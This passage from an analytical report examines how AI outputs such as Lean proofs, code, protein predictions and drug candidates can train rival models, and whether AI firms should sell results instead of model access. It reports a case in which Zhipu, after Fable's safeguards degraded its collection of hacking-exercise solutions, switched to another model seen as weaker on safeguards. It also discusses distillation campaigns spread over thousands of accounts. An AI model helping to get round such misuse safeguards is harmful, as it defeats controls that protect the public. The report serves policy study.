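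OpenAI's work also contributed to the Riemann proof. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a generalized form of the hypothesis. Two of the year's most celebrated results drew on work that a direct competitor had given away weeks earlier, though nobody knows how long either proof would have taken without it.

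The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this, Scientific American reports. The dispute suggests that knowing which method looks promising is valuable. A published proof that shows the method working is presumably more valuable.

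In these cases, ideas moved between companies whose models were already strong enough to use them, which is different from making a model more capable. Reading OpenAI's construction in November did not make Anthropic's model better at mathematics, unless Anthropic later trained it on the text. A company with a much weaker model could have read the same paper and been unable to use it.

The idea behind the 17-million-line proof stayed hidden for only about a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an outsiders' guide, splits the argument into 14 components and sums it up in three steps. First, tools from arithmetic give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. Second, a zero to the right of the critical line would break that bound, so there are none there. Third, a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the left. Alpöge had also described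 in his announcement the move he found most surprising, which was to chain together about $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts, a known kind of step, when counting primes up to $X$.

Understanding the details takes longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. Rubinstein wrote it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so models can evidently help people read proofs by competing models. The guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. The five-page paper was easier to understand, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a full walkthrough within days.

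### Checked steps as training data

A Lean proof can teach a model more directly than an ordinary paper can. For example, a proof file for $a+(b+c)=(c+b)+a$ contains only the steps, but anyone who runs it can make Lean display what remained to be proved at each point.

| Remaining goal | Next step |
|---|---|
| $a+(b+c)=(c+b)+a$ | Swap $b$ and $c$ |
| $a+(c+b)=(c+b)+a$ | Swap $a$ and $(c+b)$ |
| Nothing | |

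Each row with a step is a training example from which the student learns to write the step given the goal. A Lean proof therefore resembles an agent's trajectory with all the mistakes removed. The method is well established. In 2023, the LeanDojo project extracted nearly 100,000 theorems and their proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library, to train a model that proves theorems.

In September, Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, more than five times the size of the Mathlib library, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for it. Within three months, Anthropic released both this proof and the original Riemann proof, which together are more than ten times the size of Mathlib.

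Much of this material is probably repetitive, so a student model trained on all of it would see the same steps many times. Alpöge's 17 million lines prove theorems that can be proved in 76,000, less than 1% of the length. The shorter version may be better training material, and the two together could show a model how to simplify a long proof.

The theorems may be more useful to a rival than their proofs. The Fermat project required 29,500 intermediate theorems. A rival can delete the proofs and use reinforcement learning to train a model to prove the theorems itself, with Lean checking its attempts essentially without error. Lean is free, so no seller can cut off access to it.

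Checking that the data is sound is also quick. Rubinstein ran the compact Riemann proof through six checkers in five hours. The invariant subspace release has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse the files commercially, whereas Anthropic's terms of service restrict training on Claude's answers.

No published experiment seems to measure how much these releases improve another company's model. A fair test would compare a student model trained on them with one trained on Mathlib and exercises it generated itself.

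### What a proof leaves out

Proofs rarely mention the attempts that failed. In August a Claude research model raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model first tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, and wrote 31 million tokens in all. The source file of the invariant subspace paper has about 22,000 characters, or perhaps 7,000 tokens. If the search for that proof took a similar number of tokens, readers received about one token for every 4,400 written.

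Finished code and proofs don't show a rival how the model rules out an approach or divides up the work. Experiments with altered reasoning traces and with agents suggest that student models learn a good deal from these steps.

OpenAI's October release shows that a company can publish many results while revealing little of its method. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selective catalogue of the release, reports that it contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI had disclosed more in August, when it published walkthroughs of the reasoning alongside *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

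OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 9% of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a published result. A rival gets those results for free but doesn't learn which problems the model failed to solve, or why.

The rival also cannot choose the next problem, as an API customer could. This limits what rivals get, though less than it would if proofs contained only new tricks that nobody else could reuse. OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis introduced no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that academics had pioneered, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Human experts had begun to understand the proof within two weeks.

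### Source code, compiled programs and hosted software

A company that sells software can reveal much less than one that publishes a proof, because customers can use a program without reading it. For example, if an online shop's monthly report puts late-evening orders on the wrong day and a company sells the shop a fix, how much of the fix a rival sees depends on what the seller delivers.

| Delivered product | What a rival sees of the fix | How it could use the product in training |
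|---|---|---|
| Source code with tests | The changed lines, their comments and a test with an 11:30 p.m. order | Imitate the code, or build exercises from the tests |
| Compiled program | Machine instructions, usually without the original names or comments | Imitate decompiled code, or compare outputs on any input |
| Hosted software | A report with the right dates | Compare outputs, as fast as the seller allows |

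A comment such as "exports expect UTC, so convert only here" may be the most instructive part of a fix, because it explains an odd-looking choice. Compiling the program removes the comment. Decompilers can turn machine instructions back into something like source code, but they can't restore the comment.

Both the compiled program and the hosted one still work as an answer key. A rival can have its own model write a replacement $g$ for the seller's program $f$, run both on $n$ inputs, and use the share of matching outputs as a reward:

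$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i)=f(x_i)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If 985 of 1,000 order times give the same date, the reward is 0.985, and the 15 failures show where the replacement goes wrong. A rival with a compiled program can run this comparison millions of times on its own computers, but a seller of hosted software can limit the number of requests or close the rival's account.

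In either case, the rival learns how to rebuild one product. That can hurt the seller commercially, but it teaches a model little about programming in general. Hosted software leaks more if it passes users' requests to a language model, because customers can then collect the model's answers much as they could from a chat assistant.

### Turning public code into exercises

Source code becomes much more useful to a rival when it comes with tests and a history of changes. SWE-Gym, which Pan, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, turned public code into 2,438 exercises. Each exercise restores an open-source Python project to its state before a real fault was repaired, with everything the project needs to run already installed, and uses tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The student model receives a description of the fault and has to find its own fix.

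This took a lot of manual work, mostly to get old programs running again. SWE-smith (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a working program, introduces faults automatically and keeps those that make a test fail. The method produced about 50,000 exercises from 128 projects, because one working installation can be reused for hundreds of faults. By 2026 there were enough exercises to support collections as large as Open-SWE-Traces.

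A program that an AI company sells with its source code and tests could be used in the same way. But many such projects are already free, so it would add little unless it covered something rare, such as the control software for a chip factory.

No published experiment seems to have trained one student on final changes and an otherwise identical student on full trajectories for the same tasks. The closest evidence comes from separate projects. In SWE-RL (2025), researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using only final changes from public projects. The model read each problem, reasoned about it and wrote a fix, and was rewarded for how closely the fix's text resembled the human one. The resulting system solved 41.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-smith trained a 32-billion-parameter student on about 5,000 trajectories, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet,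 and the student solved 40.2%.

The two scores don't show that final changes are as good as trajectories, because Meta's model was twice as large and its system chose among many candidate fixes for each problem, while SWE-smith's student had a single attempt. But SWE-RL shows that a student can learn a good deal from a finished change when it has to work out for itself how to get there. In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, students that only imitated final answers got worse.

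### Model-written text on the public web

A rival can also collect a model's output unintentionally and without buying it, because customers publish what models write for them. DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers got into its pretraining data this way. A developer that collects public pages has usually not agreed to the terms under which the output was sold.

The amount of such text is large, although the estimates rely on detectors that make mistakes. Graphite, a marketing firm, examined 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of newly published articles. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2025) estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub in December 2024, and about 12% of those posted by programmers in China. These figures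 are old, and both shares are probably much higher now.

The effect of this text on the models that train on it is harder to determine. The FineWeb team, which built a large public dataset from Common Crawl, counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". The phrases became much more common in archives collected after ChatGPT's release, and small models trained on those archives tended to do better on tests, with a correlation of 0.59. The team warned that this doesn't establish a cause, since newer archives also differ in other ways.

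Shumailov and colleagues (2024), however, found that when they trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, the text lost variety and eventually became nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that this did not happen when they kept the original human text and added the model-written text to it, which is closer to how the web grows.

The web is a poor substitute for a campaign aimed at a particular skill if a rival wants to train on AI output. It contains the emails, articles and programs that customers chose to publish, rarely with the reasoning behind them. The companies that sold this text can also train on it. Code is the most likely exception, because projects on GitHub often include tests that can turn them into training exercises.

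## Protein structures and drug candidates

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines which molecules can bind to it and act as drugs. Google DeepMind has given away more than 200 million protein shapes predicted by its model AlphaFold 2. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs keeps its models private and sells drug designs. Other developers have trained models on millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, but a single drug candidate gives them very little to train on.

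### Training on AlphaFold 2's predictions

Working out a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such results, has collected around 250,000 structures over several decades, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind released the model in 2021, and in 2022 it expanded its free database of predictions to cover nearly every catalogued protein.

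These predictions can also teach a model inverse folding, the reverse task of finding a sequence that folds into a given shape. Protein designers need this skill. In *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues trained a model, ESM-IF1, on about 16,000 experimental structures and AlphaFold 2's predictions for 12 million sequences. On proteins unlike those in its training set, it correctly predicted the natural amino acid at 51.6% of positions, compared with 38.3% when trained on the experimental structures alone.

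The uplift was smaller than the difference between those two numbers, because a much smaller model scored 42.2% without any predictions. Measured against that model, the uplift from AlphaFold 2's output was 9.4 points. The smaller model could not use the extra data, and its score fell to 38.6% when Hsu and colleagues added the predictions.

AlphaFold 2's mistakes did limited harm here because the predicted structures were only inputs, and the sequences ESM-IF1 learned to produce were real. Even so, *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) found that correcting systematic errors in the predicted structures improved inverse-folding models.

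*Reinforcement learning on structure-conditioned categorical diffusion for protein inverse folding* (2024) describes a model trained on 100,000 predicted structures from the database, less than 1% of the number used to train ESM-IF1. The model came close to ESM-IF1's accuracy and beat it on one test set.

Models that predict structures have also trained on AlphaFold 2's output. The largest version of *SimpleFold* (2025) trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and 8.6 million predicted ones. *SeedFold* (2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, used 180,540 experimental structures and 26.4 million predicted ones. Its developers say it needed so many predictions because newer models mostly lack the geometric rules built into AlphaFold 2, such as the rule that rotating a protein does not change its shape. They have to learn these rules from examples, which AlphaFold 2 can supply in any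 quantity.

To test how much the predictions mattered, ByteDance's researchers removed them partway through training. The model immediately got worse at predicting the shapes of single proteins, though its predictions of how molecules fit together worsened less, at least in the short term.

Access to AlphaFold 2 was probably more useful to these developers than the database. Hsu and colleagues ran the model on sequences they had chosen, months before the database reached 200 million structures. ByteDance took only 3.3 million structures from the database and produced the other 23 million by running AlphaFold 2 on proteins from microbes in the environment. Only about 2 million of those resembled any structure it had taken from the database. A developer with the model, like an API customer, can generate the training examples its student model still needs.

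### How rivals reproduced AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so this version had more commercial value. At first outsiders could use it only through a website, AlphaFold Server, which is for non-commercial use. Its terms forbid using the output to train similar models, and each job is limited to 5,000 tokens, according to EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold database. A token here is an amino acid, a unit of DNA or RNA, or an atom of a small molecule.

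The Scientist in Progress blog post *AlphaFold 3* reports a limit of 30 predictions a day and a fixed list from which users must pick small molecules. At that rate, one account would need almost 1,200 years to collect 13 million structures. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted in its February statement could do it in 18 days. But the fixed list would still keep them from collecting predictions for new druglike molecules, the ones a competitor in drug design would most want.

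Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024 and offered the parameters to academic researchers on request. This removed the daily limit, but the request form repeats the ban on training similar models with the output.

By then other developers already had substitutes. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released its Chai-1 model with a technical report in September. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) presented a fully open model from MIT that was first described on 20 November 2024. ByteDance followed with Protenix in January 2025. The table shows the percentage of cases in FoldBench in which each model correctly predicted how two molecules fit together. FoldBench is a set of structures that became public after the cutoff for the models' training data.

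| Model | First report | Protein and small molecule | Antibody and its target | Two proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 64.9 | 47.9 | 72.9 |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 51.2 | 23.6 | 68.5 |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 55.0 | 33.5 | 68.3 |
| Protenix (later 2025 version) | January 2025 | 62.3 | 41.0 | 71.5 |
| SeedFold | December 2025 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 74.0 |

Early claims of parity with AlphaFold 3 were premature. The MIT Jameel Clinic, which helped develop Boltz-1, reported that the model matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". On FoldBench, both models trailed AlphaFold 3 by about 10 points or more on small molecules and by a wider margin on antibodies.

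In February 2026 ByteDance announced that its reproduction, Protenix-v1, outperformed AlphaFold 3 with the same model size, training cutoff and computation per prediction, according to the blog The Daily Pac (2026). But the OpenFold3 Team, which developed another reproduction, found in its *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* that no reproduction had fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule. AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall at placing small molecules, and its antibody predictions improved more with repeated attempts. Rivals therefore needed about four months to offer a usable substitute for AlphaFold 3 and almost two years to come close to matching its performance.

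Wohlwend and colleagues achieved this mainly with DeepMind's published method. They started from the supplement to the AlphaFold 3 paper and the public archive of experimental structures, then added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, a free reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They also changed parts of the design, and training took about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time.

The OpenFold3 Team likewise followed DeepMind's description, including its recipe for making extra training data, and ran AlphaFold 2 on 13 million sequences. Even with a detailed recipe, the team found several bugs in its first version, including one where the program multiplied the labels of two protein chains instead of checking whether they matched.

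Neither account mentions training on AlphaFold 3's output. Outsiders can partly check this, because both groups published their training data. The ban on training with the output therefore did little to stop these reproductions. The paper explained the method, and AlphaFold 2 could produce much of the data.

The licence did make comparisons harder. ByteDance's researchers could not include AlphaFold 3's detailed results in their SeedFold paper, and the OpenFold3 Team needed an academic collaborator to run AlphaFold 3 for it.

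### What a drug candidate reveals

A company that buys a drug candidate gets the structure of a molecule and a file of measurements, such as how strongly the molecule binds to its target, how long it stays in an animal's blood and whether it damages the liver. The file may also cover related molecules that the seller's chemists made during development.

A rough calculation shows how little information this is. Chemists often put the number of possible druglike molecules at around $10^{60}$, so picking out one takes

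$$\log_2 10^{60} \approx 199$$

bits. A measurement with three digits adds about 10 bits. Suppose that the file has 50 measurements of the candidate and covers 200 relatives. Each relative might take 30 bits to specify, enough to choose among a billion variants, and have five measurements of its own. For comparison, the last row shows 10,000 agent transcripts, Anthropic's volume threshold for a successful distillation attack. It assumes that the model wrote 10,000 tokens in each transcript, at 3 bits a token.

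| Material | Calculation | Information |
|---|---|---|
| The molecule | $\log_2 10^{60}$ | about 200 bits |
| Its measurements | 50 × 10 | 500 bits |
| 200 related molecules | 200 × (30 + 5 × 10) | 16,000 bits |
| 10,000 agent transcripts | 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 | 300 million bits |

On these assumptions, the transcripts contain about 18,000 times as much information as the whole drug file. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but correcting them would hardly close the gap. The drug file also contains less of the model's own work than its size suggests, because the measurements come from laboratories. A rival can learn from them about the molecule and the body, but not directly about the model that designed the molecule. The measurements may still be worth more per bit than the transcripts, since computers can't yet replace all these experiments.

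The most useful missing material is the rejected designs. Suppose the seller's model scored a million molecules before its chemists made a few hundred. The scores alone would hold about 10 million bits, and they would show what the model considers a good molecule. A rival with pairs of chosen and rejected designs could train its own scoring model $s$ by minimizing

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-(s(\text{chosen})-s(\text{rejected}))}\right)$$

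If the student gives the chosen and rejected molecules the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen one 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. If the rival has only the chosen molecule, the student has nothing to compare it with and could do perfectly by giving every molecule a high score. The rival could use random molecules as the rejected ones, but they are easy to tell from a drug. The student would learn more from a near miss, such as a molecule that bound just as strongly but broke down too quickly in the blood.

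A generative model can learn from good examples alone, as ESM-IF1 did. But even the inverse-folding model that used less data needed 100,000 examples, and a drug company might sell a handful of candidates a year.

### What patents make public

A buyer can keep its file secret, but a company that wants a patent has to publish much of the same material. US law requires it to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A drug patent usually gives the structures of the molecules, instructions for making them and some test results, often for dozens or hundreds of related compounds. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, years before the drug could reach patients.

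Patent law does not require an inventor to explain how the idea arose, so a company can patent a molecule without publishing its model, prompts or scores, or listing every design it rejected. It also doesn't have to say which of its examples it intends to develop, so a reader may have to guess.

Broader patents require more disclosure. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered patents on a whole class of antibodies that bind to a certain protein and block its effect. Amgen had given the sequences of 26 antibodies and a method of finding more by trial and error. The court held that this was not enough to let others make the full class. A company with a good design model could list more examples and so meet the standard more easily, but the examples would also give rivals more to train on.

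Patents already supply a lot of public training data. The chemist Daniel Lowe extracted more than a million chemical reactions from US patents, and researchers have widely used them to train models that plan how to make a molecule. The public database SureChEMBL automatically collects chemical structures from patents. BindingDB, also public, collects measurements of how strongly molecules bind to proteins, including many from patents.

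Some of these measurements, through BindingDB, helped to train *Boltz-2*, an open competitor to commercial drug-design models. The successor to Boltz-1, it predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein as well as the molecule's position. The data came from decades of work across the whole industry, so a single AI company's patents would add only a little.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet founded in 2021, has moved from publishing its methods to keeping them secret. It helped create AlphaFold 3, whose paper gave rivals the method they followed to build their own models. In February 2026 it presented a more powerful system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), in a 27-page report that contains results but hardly any description of its methods.

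Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of the Runs N' Poses test, where the proteins and small molecules are very different from those in the training data. On antibodies, it produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. It also predicted binding strength better than slow physics-based simulations. The company ran these tests itself, and outsiders can't run the system to check the results.

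Rivals learned from the report that such accuracy is possible, but not how to achieve it. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who works on OpenFold3, called the system a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". He inferred from its results on unfamiliar molecules that the company must have done something quite new.

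Outsiders disagree about whether the secret is private data or better methods. A scientist at the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get drug companies' private data, which might explain some of the improvement. Gabriele Corso, one of the developers of Boltz-2, thought private data had not been essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, rivals could catch up by finding better methods; otherwise, they would also need comparable data.

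Isomorphic Labs sells access to its scientists and their designs through partnerships. It had deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis by February, and announced one with MSD on 19 November. MSD will supply curated data and Isomorphic will supply predictions and designs for cancer drugs, according to the news site AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). In such a deal, the seller may learn as much as the buyer, depending on what the contract lets the seller do with the buyer's data.

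Partners pay mostly for success. Dubach (2026), a blogger, puts the upfront cash in Isomorphic's earlier deals at $82.5 million, about 2% of their advertised value. The rest depends on results that may take many years.

Those results are still some way off. When Isomorphic Labs announced $5 billion in new investment in November, it reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases but was still working towards its first clinical trials. It had aimed to start them by the end of 2025, according to AiSeek. The company named no molecules or targets in the announcement, so rivals can learn even less from it than they would from a patent.

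### Copying a molecule and copying the skill

Once the structure of a small-molecule drug is public, other companies can usually make the drug. Patents stop them from selling it, normally until 20 years after filing. But a competitor can design a slightly different molecule that the patent does not cover. It then benefits from the original company's most expensive discovery, which is often that blocking a particular protein helps patients.

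The molecule may also show where on the protein a drug can bind. For example, researchers knew for about 15 years of one main place where drugs could attach to cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. Laboratory work then revealed a second, hidden pocket, and IsoDDE could predict the location of both from cereblon's sequence alone. Suppose a company had discovered the second pocket with such a model and patented a drug that fits it. Rivals could work out where the drug binds and design their own molecules for that pocket, but they would be no better at finding hidden pockets on other proteins.

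A rival could learn that more general skill only from a large number of candidates. A company that published ten candidates a year, each with 200 related molecules, would release about 2,000 molecules a year. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to reach 100,000, the number of protein structures behind the smaller inverse-folding dataset. Designing drugs is a different task and might need more or fewer examples.

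They have better options. Only about 2% of public protein structures include a druglike molecule, but drug companies hold thousands more such structures privately, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Several companies have agreed to train OpenFold3, each on its own 4,000 to 8,000 examples, and to combine the trained models without sharing the data. The combined model would learn from about 20,000 pairs of proteins and druglike molecules, none of which have to come from Isomorphic.

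## Selling services or withholding the model

A company worried about copying can stop selling access to its best model, use it internally and charge for the results. Supporters argue that selling results earns more than selling access, reveals less to rivals and leaves the seller in control of how people use the model. Since April 2026, Anthropic has tried a milder version with Claude Mythos, a family of models that are unusually good at hacking.

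### What a result earns

A fast programmer might write 400 working lines in an eight-hour day at $100 an hour, or $2 a line. OpenAI once charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model. A line of code has about 10 tokens, so the model's price was $0.00002 a line, 1/100,000 of the programmer's. The model's code was much less reliable. But a company whose model could do the whole job would be giving away nearly all of its value by selling tokens at that price.

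The gap has narrowed since then. Anthropic's product page for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the family, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, or $0.0004 a line. Suppose a basic mobile app has 20,000 lines and a development firm charges $50,000 for it. Writing every line once would cost $8 in tokens. Even if reasoning, rereading files and failed attempts multiplied that by 100, the bill would be $800. A firm with its own model could charge half the usual price and have $24,200 left for staff and profit.

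Part of that margin would pay for finding out what customers need, connecting the app to their other systems and taking responsibility for its mistakes. The margin would last only while nobody else sold comparable access. If a competitor sold the same $800 worth of tokens to anyone, every development firm could use them, and the price of an app would fall towards its new cost. The argument therefore works best for a company whose model nobody can match.

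*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 newsletter article from Big Technology, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends that a company with a long lead sell its models at a high markup. A company with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might do better to keep its best models to itself and build products that competitors can't build with older models. But the article doesn't consider copying, which may shorten a company's lead if it sells access to a model far ahead of the rest.

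A company that withdraws its models loses the API revenue at once, while a new business takes time to build. Suppose it earns $10 on the tokens for a typical job and would earn $5,000 by doing the job itself. Services then pay better if the company wins more than one in 500 of the jobs its API customers do now. Even that share could be hard to win, because those customers include banks, hospitals, law firms and game studios, and an AI company would have to learn each of these trades or give up the revenue from it.

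A company could start more easily by hiring programmers, giving them the model and finding clients through freelance marketplaces. It could also write one program and sell it to many customers, which earns far more than writing it for a single client but requires guessing correctly what customers will want. In drug design, Isomorphic Labs avoids part of the problem by working with companies that already know the trade.

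AI companies have already moved some way towards selling products. Big Technology's examples are Claude Code, Claude Design and the coding features in ChatGPT. But these still show users much of what the model writes, so a rival can learn from them in much the same way as from any other agent or chat assistant. Only products that deliver finished work would give the model the protection that the argument depends on.

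### Customers who fear their supplier

A supplier that does its customers' work may come to compete with them. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn that AI companies could learn a trade from their customers' prompts and files and then enter it. This is close to distillation in reverse, because the seller learns from the buyer. Dinneen and Vagle don't know whether any AI company does this, but they think software, law and finance are the most exposed, because customers in these fields type their actual product into the model.

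OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers not to train on their content. The contracts define that content as inputs and outputs, which may leave out usage patterns or summaries the company derives from them. It is also unclear whether the promises cover other uses, such as building a test set from a customer's files. A customer would have trouble noticing a breach, since only the AI company knows what it trains on. Dinneen and Vagle suggest contracts that list what the supplier may do and forbid everything else.

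The law offers customers little help beyond the contract. To sue over a trade secret, a company has to identify a specific piece of information, but the valuable part of what a supplier learns may be a general picture built from millions of prompts. American antitrust law mainly stops companies from excluding rivals. It doesn't stop a supplier from demanding data as a condition of sale, and courts would usually see the supplier's entry into a customer's market as more competition. European regulators did object when Amazon allegedly used its sellers' private data to compete with them. Amazon promised to stop, and the Digital Markets Act later banned the practice, but only for a list of services that doesn't include AI.

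Selling services instead of access would make this worse. A law firm might buy text from an AI company, but not from one that also gives legal advice. The firm also reveals more when it hands over a whole case than when it asks separate questions. However, some of what a good lawyer knows never appears in a file. Worried customers can also switch to another company's model or run an open one themselves, so an AI company that competes with its customers might lose them.

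Safety rules add to the tension because a seller has to keep records to catch misuse. Dinneen and Vagle note that Fable 5, the version of Mythos on general sale, was not available to organizations that require Anthropic to store nothing. By default, Anthropic stores data from the Mythos models for 30 days. It is developing a system that would run the safety checks on data stored in the customer's infrastructure, which could remove much of this conflict.

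### What a result reveals, and who controls its use

The best-supported part of the argument is that selling results reveals less than selling access to the model. A student model trained on finished code or proofs gets no examples of the failed attempts and repairs, and buying enough finished work to train on is impractically expensive. At $50,000 each, 1,500 finished apps, the number of examples in one of *SWE-Trail*'s training sets, would cost $75 million. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues paid less than two cents per API answer.

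Selling results is the strictest form of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. Users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Shevlane's examples include OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could use through an API, and DeepMind's early predictions of coronavirus protein structures, which biologists received without access to AlphaFold 2.

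Shevlane considered hosting a model better than publishing it with some of the information missing. Microsoft researchers had tried the latter with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive answers, so they released the model without the code that makes it produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer also can't take back published information or stop people from passing it on. With a hosted model, the developer can close an account or remove a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

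Shevlane's scheme has two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, while reproduction controls keep users from making a version without those limits. Use controls achieve little without reproduction controls, because a student model doesn't inherit them. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries to prevent model stealing, but this looks less promising now than it did in 2022, because campaigns have since spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

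A company that sells only results has much tighter control over how its model is used. Its staff choose the jobs and can inspect the work before delivering it, and a customer who buys an app cannot ask the model for malware. Someone could still split a harmful project into innocent-looking orders, but the seller would have a chance to review each one. The company also takes on more responsibility, because if it builds a complete product, it is probably liable when the product fails. For some kinds of software, the possible damages have no obvious limit.

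### Mythos for partners, Fable for everyone else

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to sell it to the public. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic offered the model to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair security flaws before attackers with similar models could exploit them. By June, these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

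Under Glasswing, Anthropic sold restricted access to the model rather than a service. Partners used the model through an API at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free credits. If partners spent all $100 million on output, they would get 800 billion tokens, twice the upper end of Interconnects' estimate for the two largest campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Glasswing therefore did not limit how much text left the company, and Anthropic relied on partners not to train a rival model on the text or pass it on.

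For everyone else, Anthropic developed the Fable models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Customers seem to lose little in other areas. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards took effect. Organizations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

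The safeguards against misuse can also prevent copying, since a blocked request produces nothing to train on. Anthropic describes such a case, GTG-16006, in its September threat report. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and tried to collect Fable's solutions. The safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually switched from Fable to another American company's top model for the solutions and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models because they considered the safeguards weaker.

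This is good evidence that blocking a skill makes it harder to copy from the product that blocks it. But Zhipu still got solutions elsewhere, so the main effect may have been to change which model it copied. Anthropic doesn't report how well GLM 5.3 learned to hack, or how it knows why the employees switched. If both American companies had blocked the exercises, Zhipu would have had to rely on older models, open ones or its own reinforcement learning.

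Blocking hacking requests also can't hide the skills that hacking depends on. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, and Fable's customers pay for that same ability. A rival could train its own model on Fable's ordinary programming work, and Anthropic's distillation experiments suggest this alone would help the model with hacking. The rival could then train the model further on hacking exercises that can be graded automatically.

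Kimi K3, which the White House says Moonshot made by distilling Fable 5, may be an example of the safeguards working. It comes close to Fable 5 on general benchmarks. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, it never ran code of its own choosing on a target in 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the results as support for the accusation. They would fit a model that had learned programming but not hacking from Fable, but they would fit equally well if Moonshot had never used Fable and had put little effort into hacking.

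### Contractors who reached Mythos anyway

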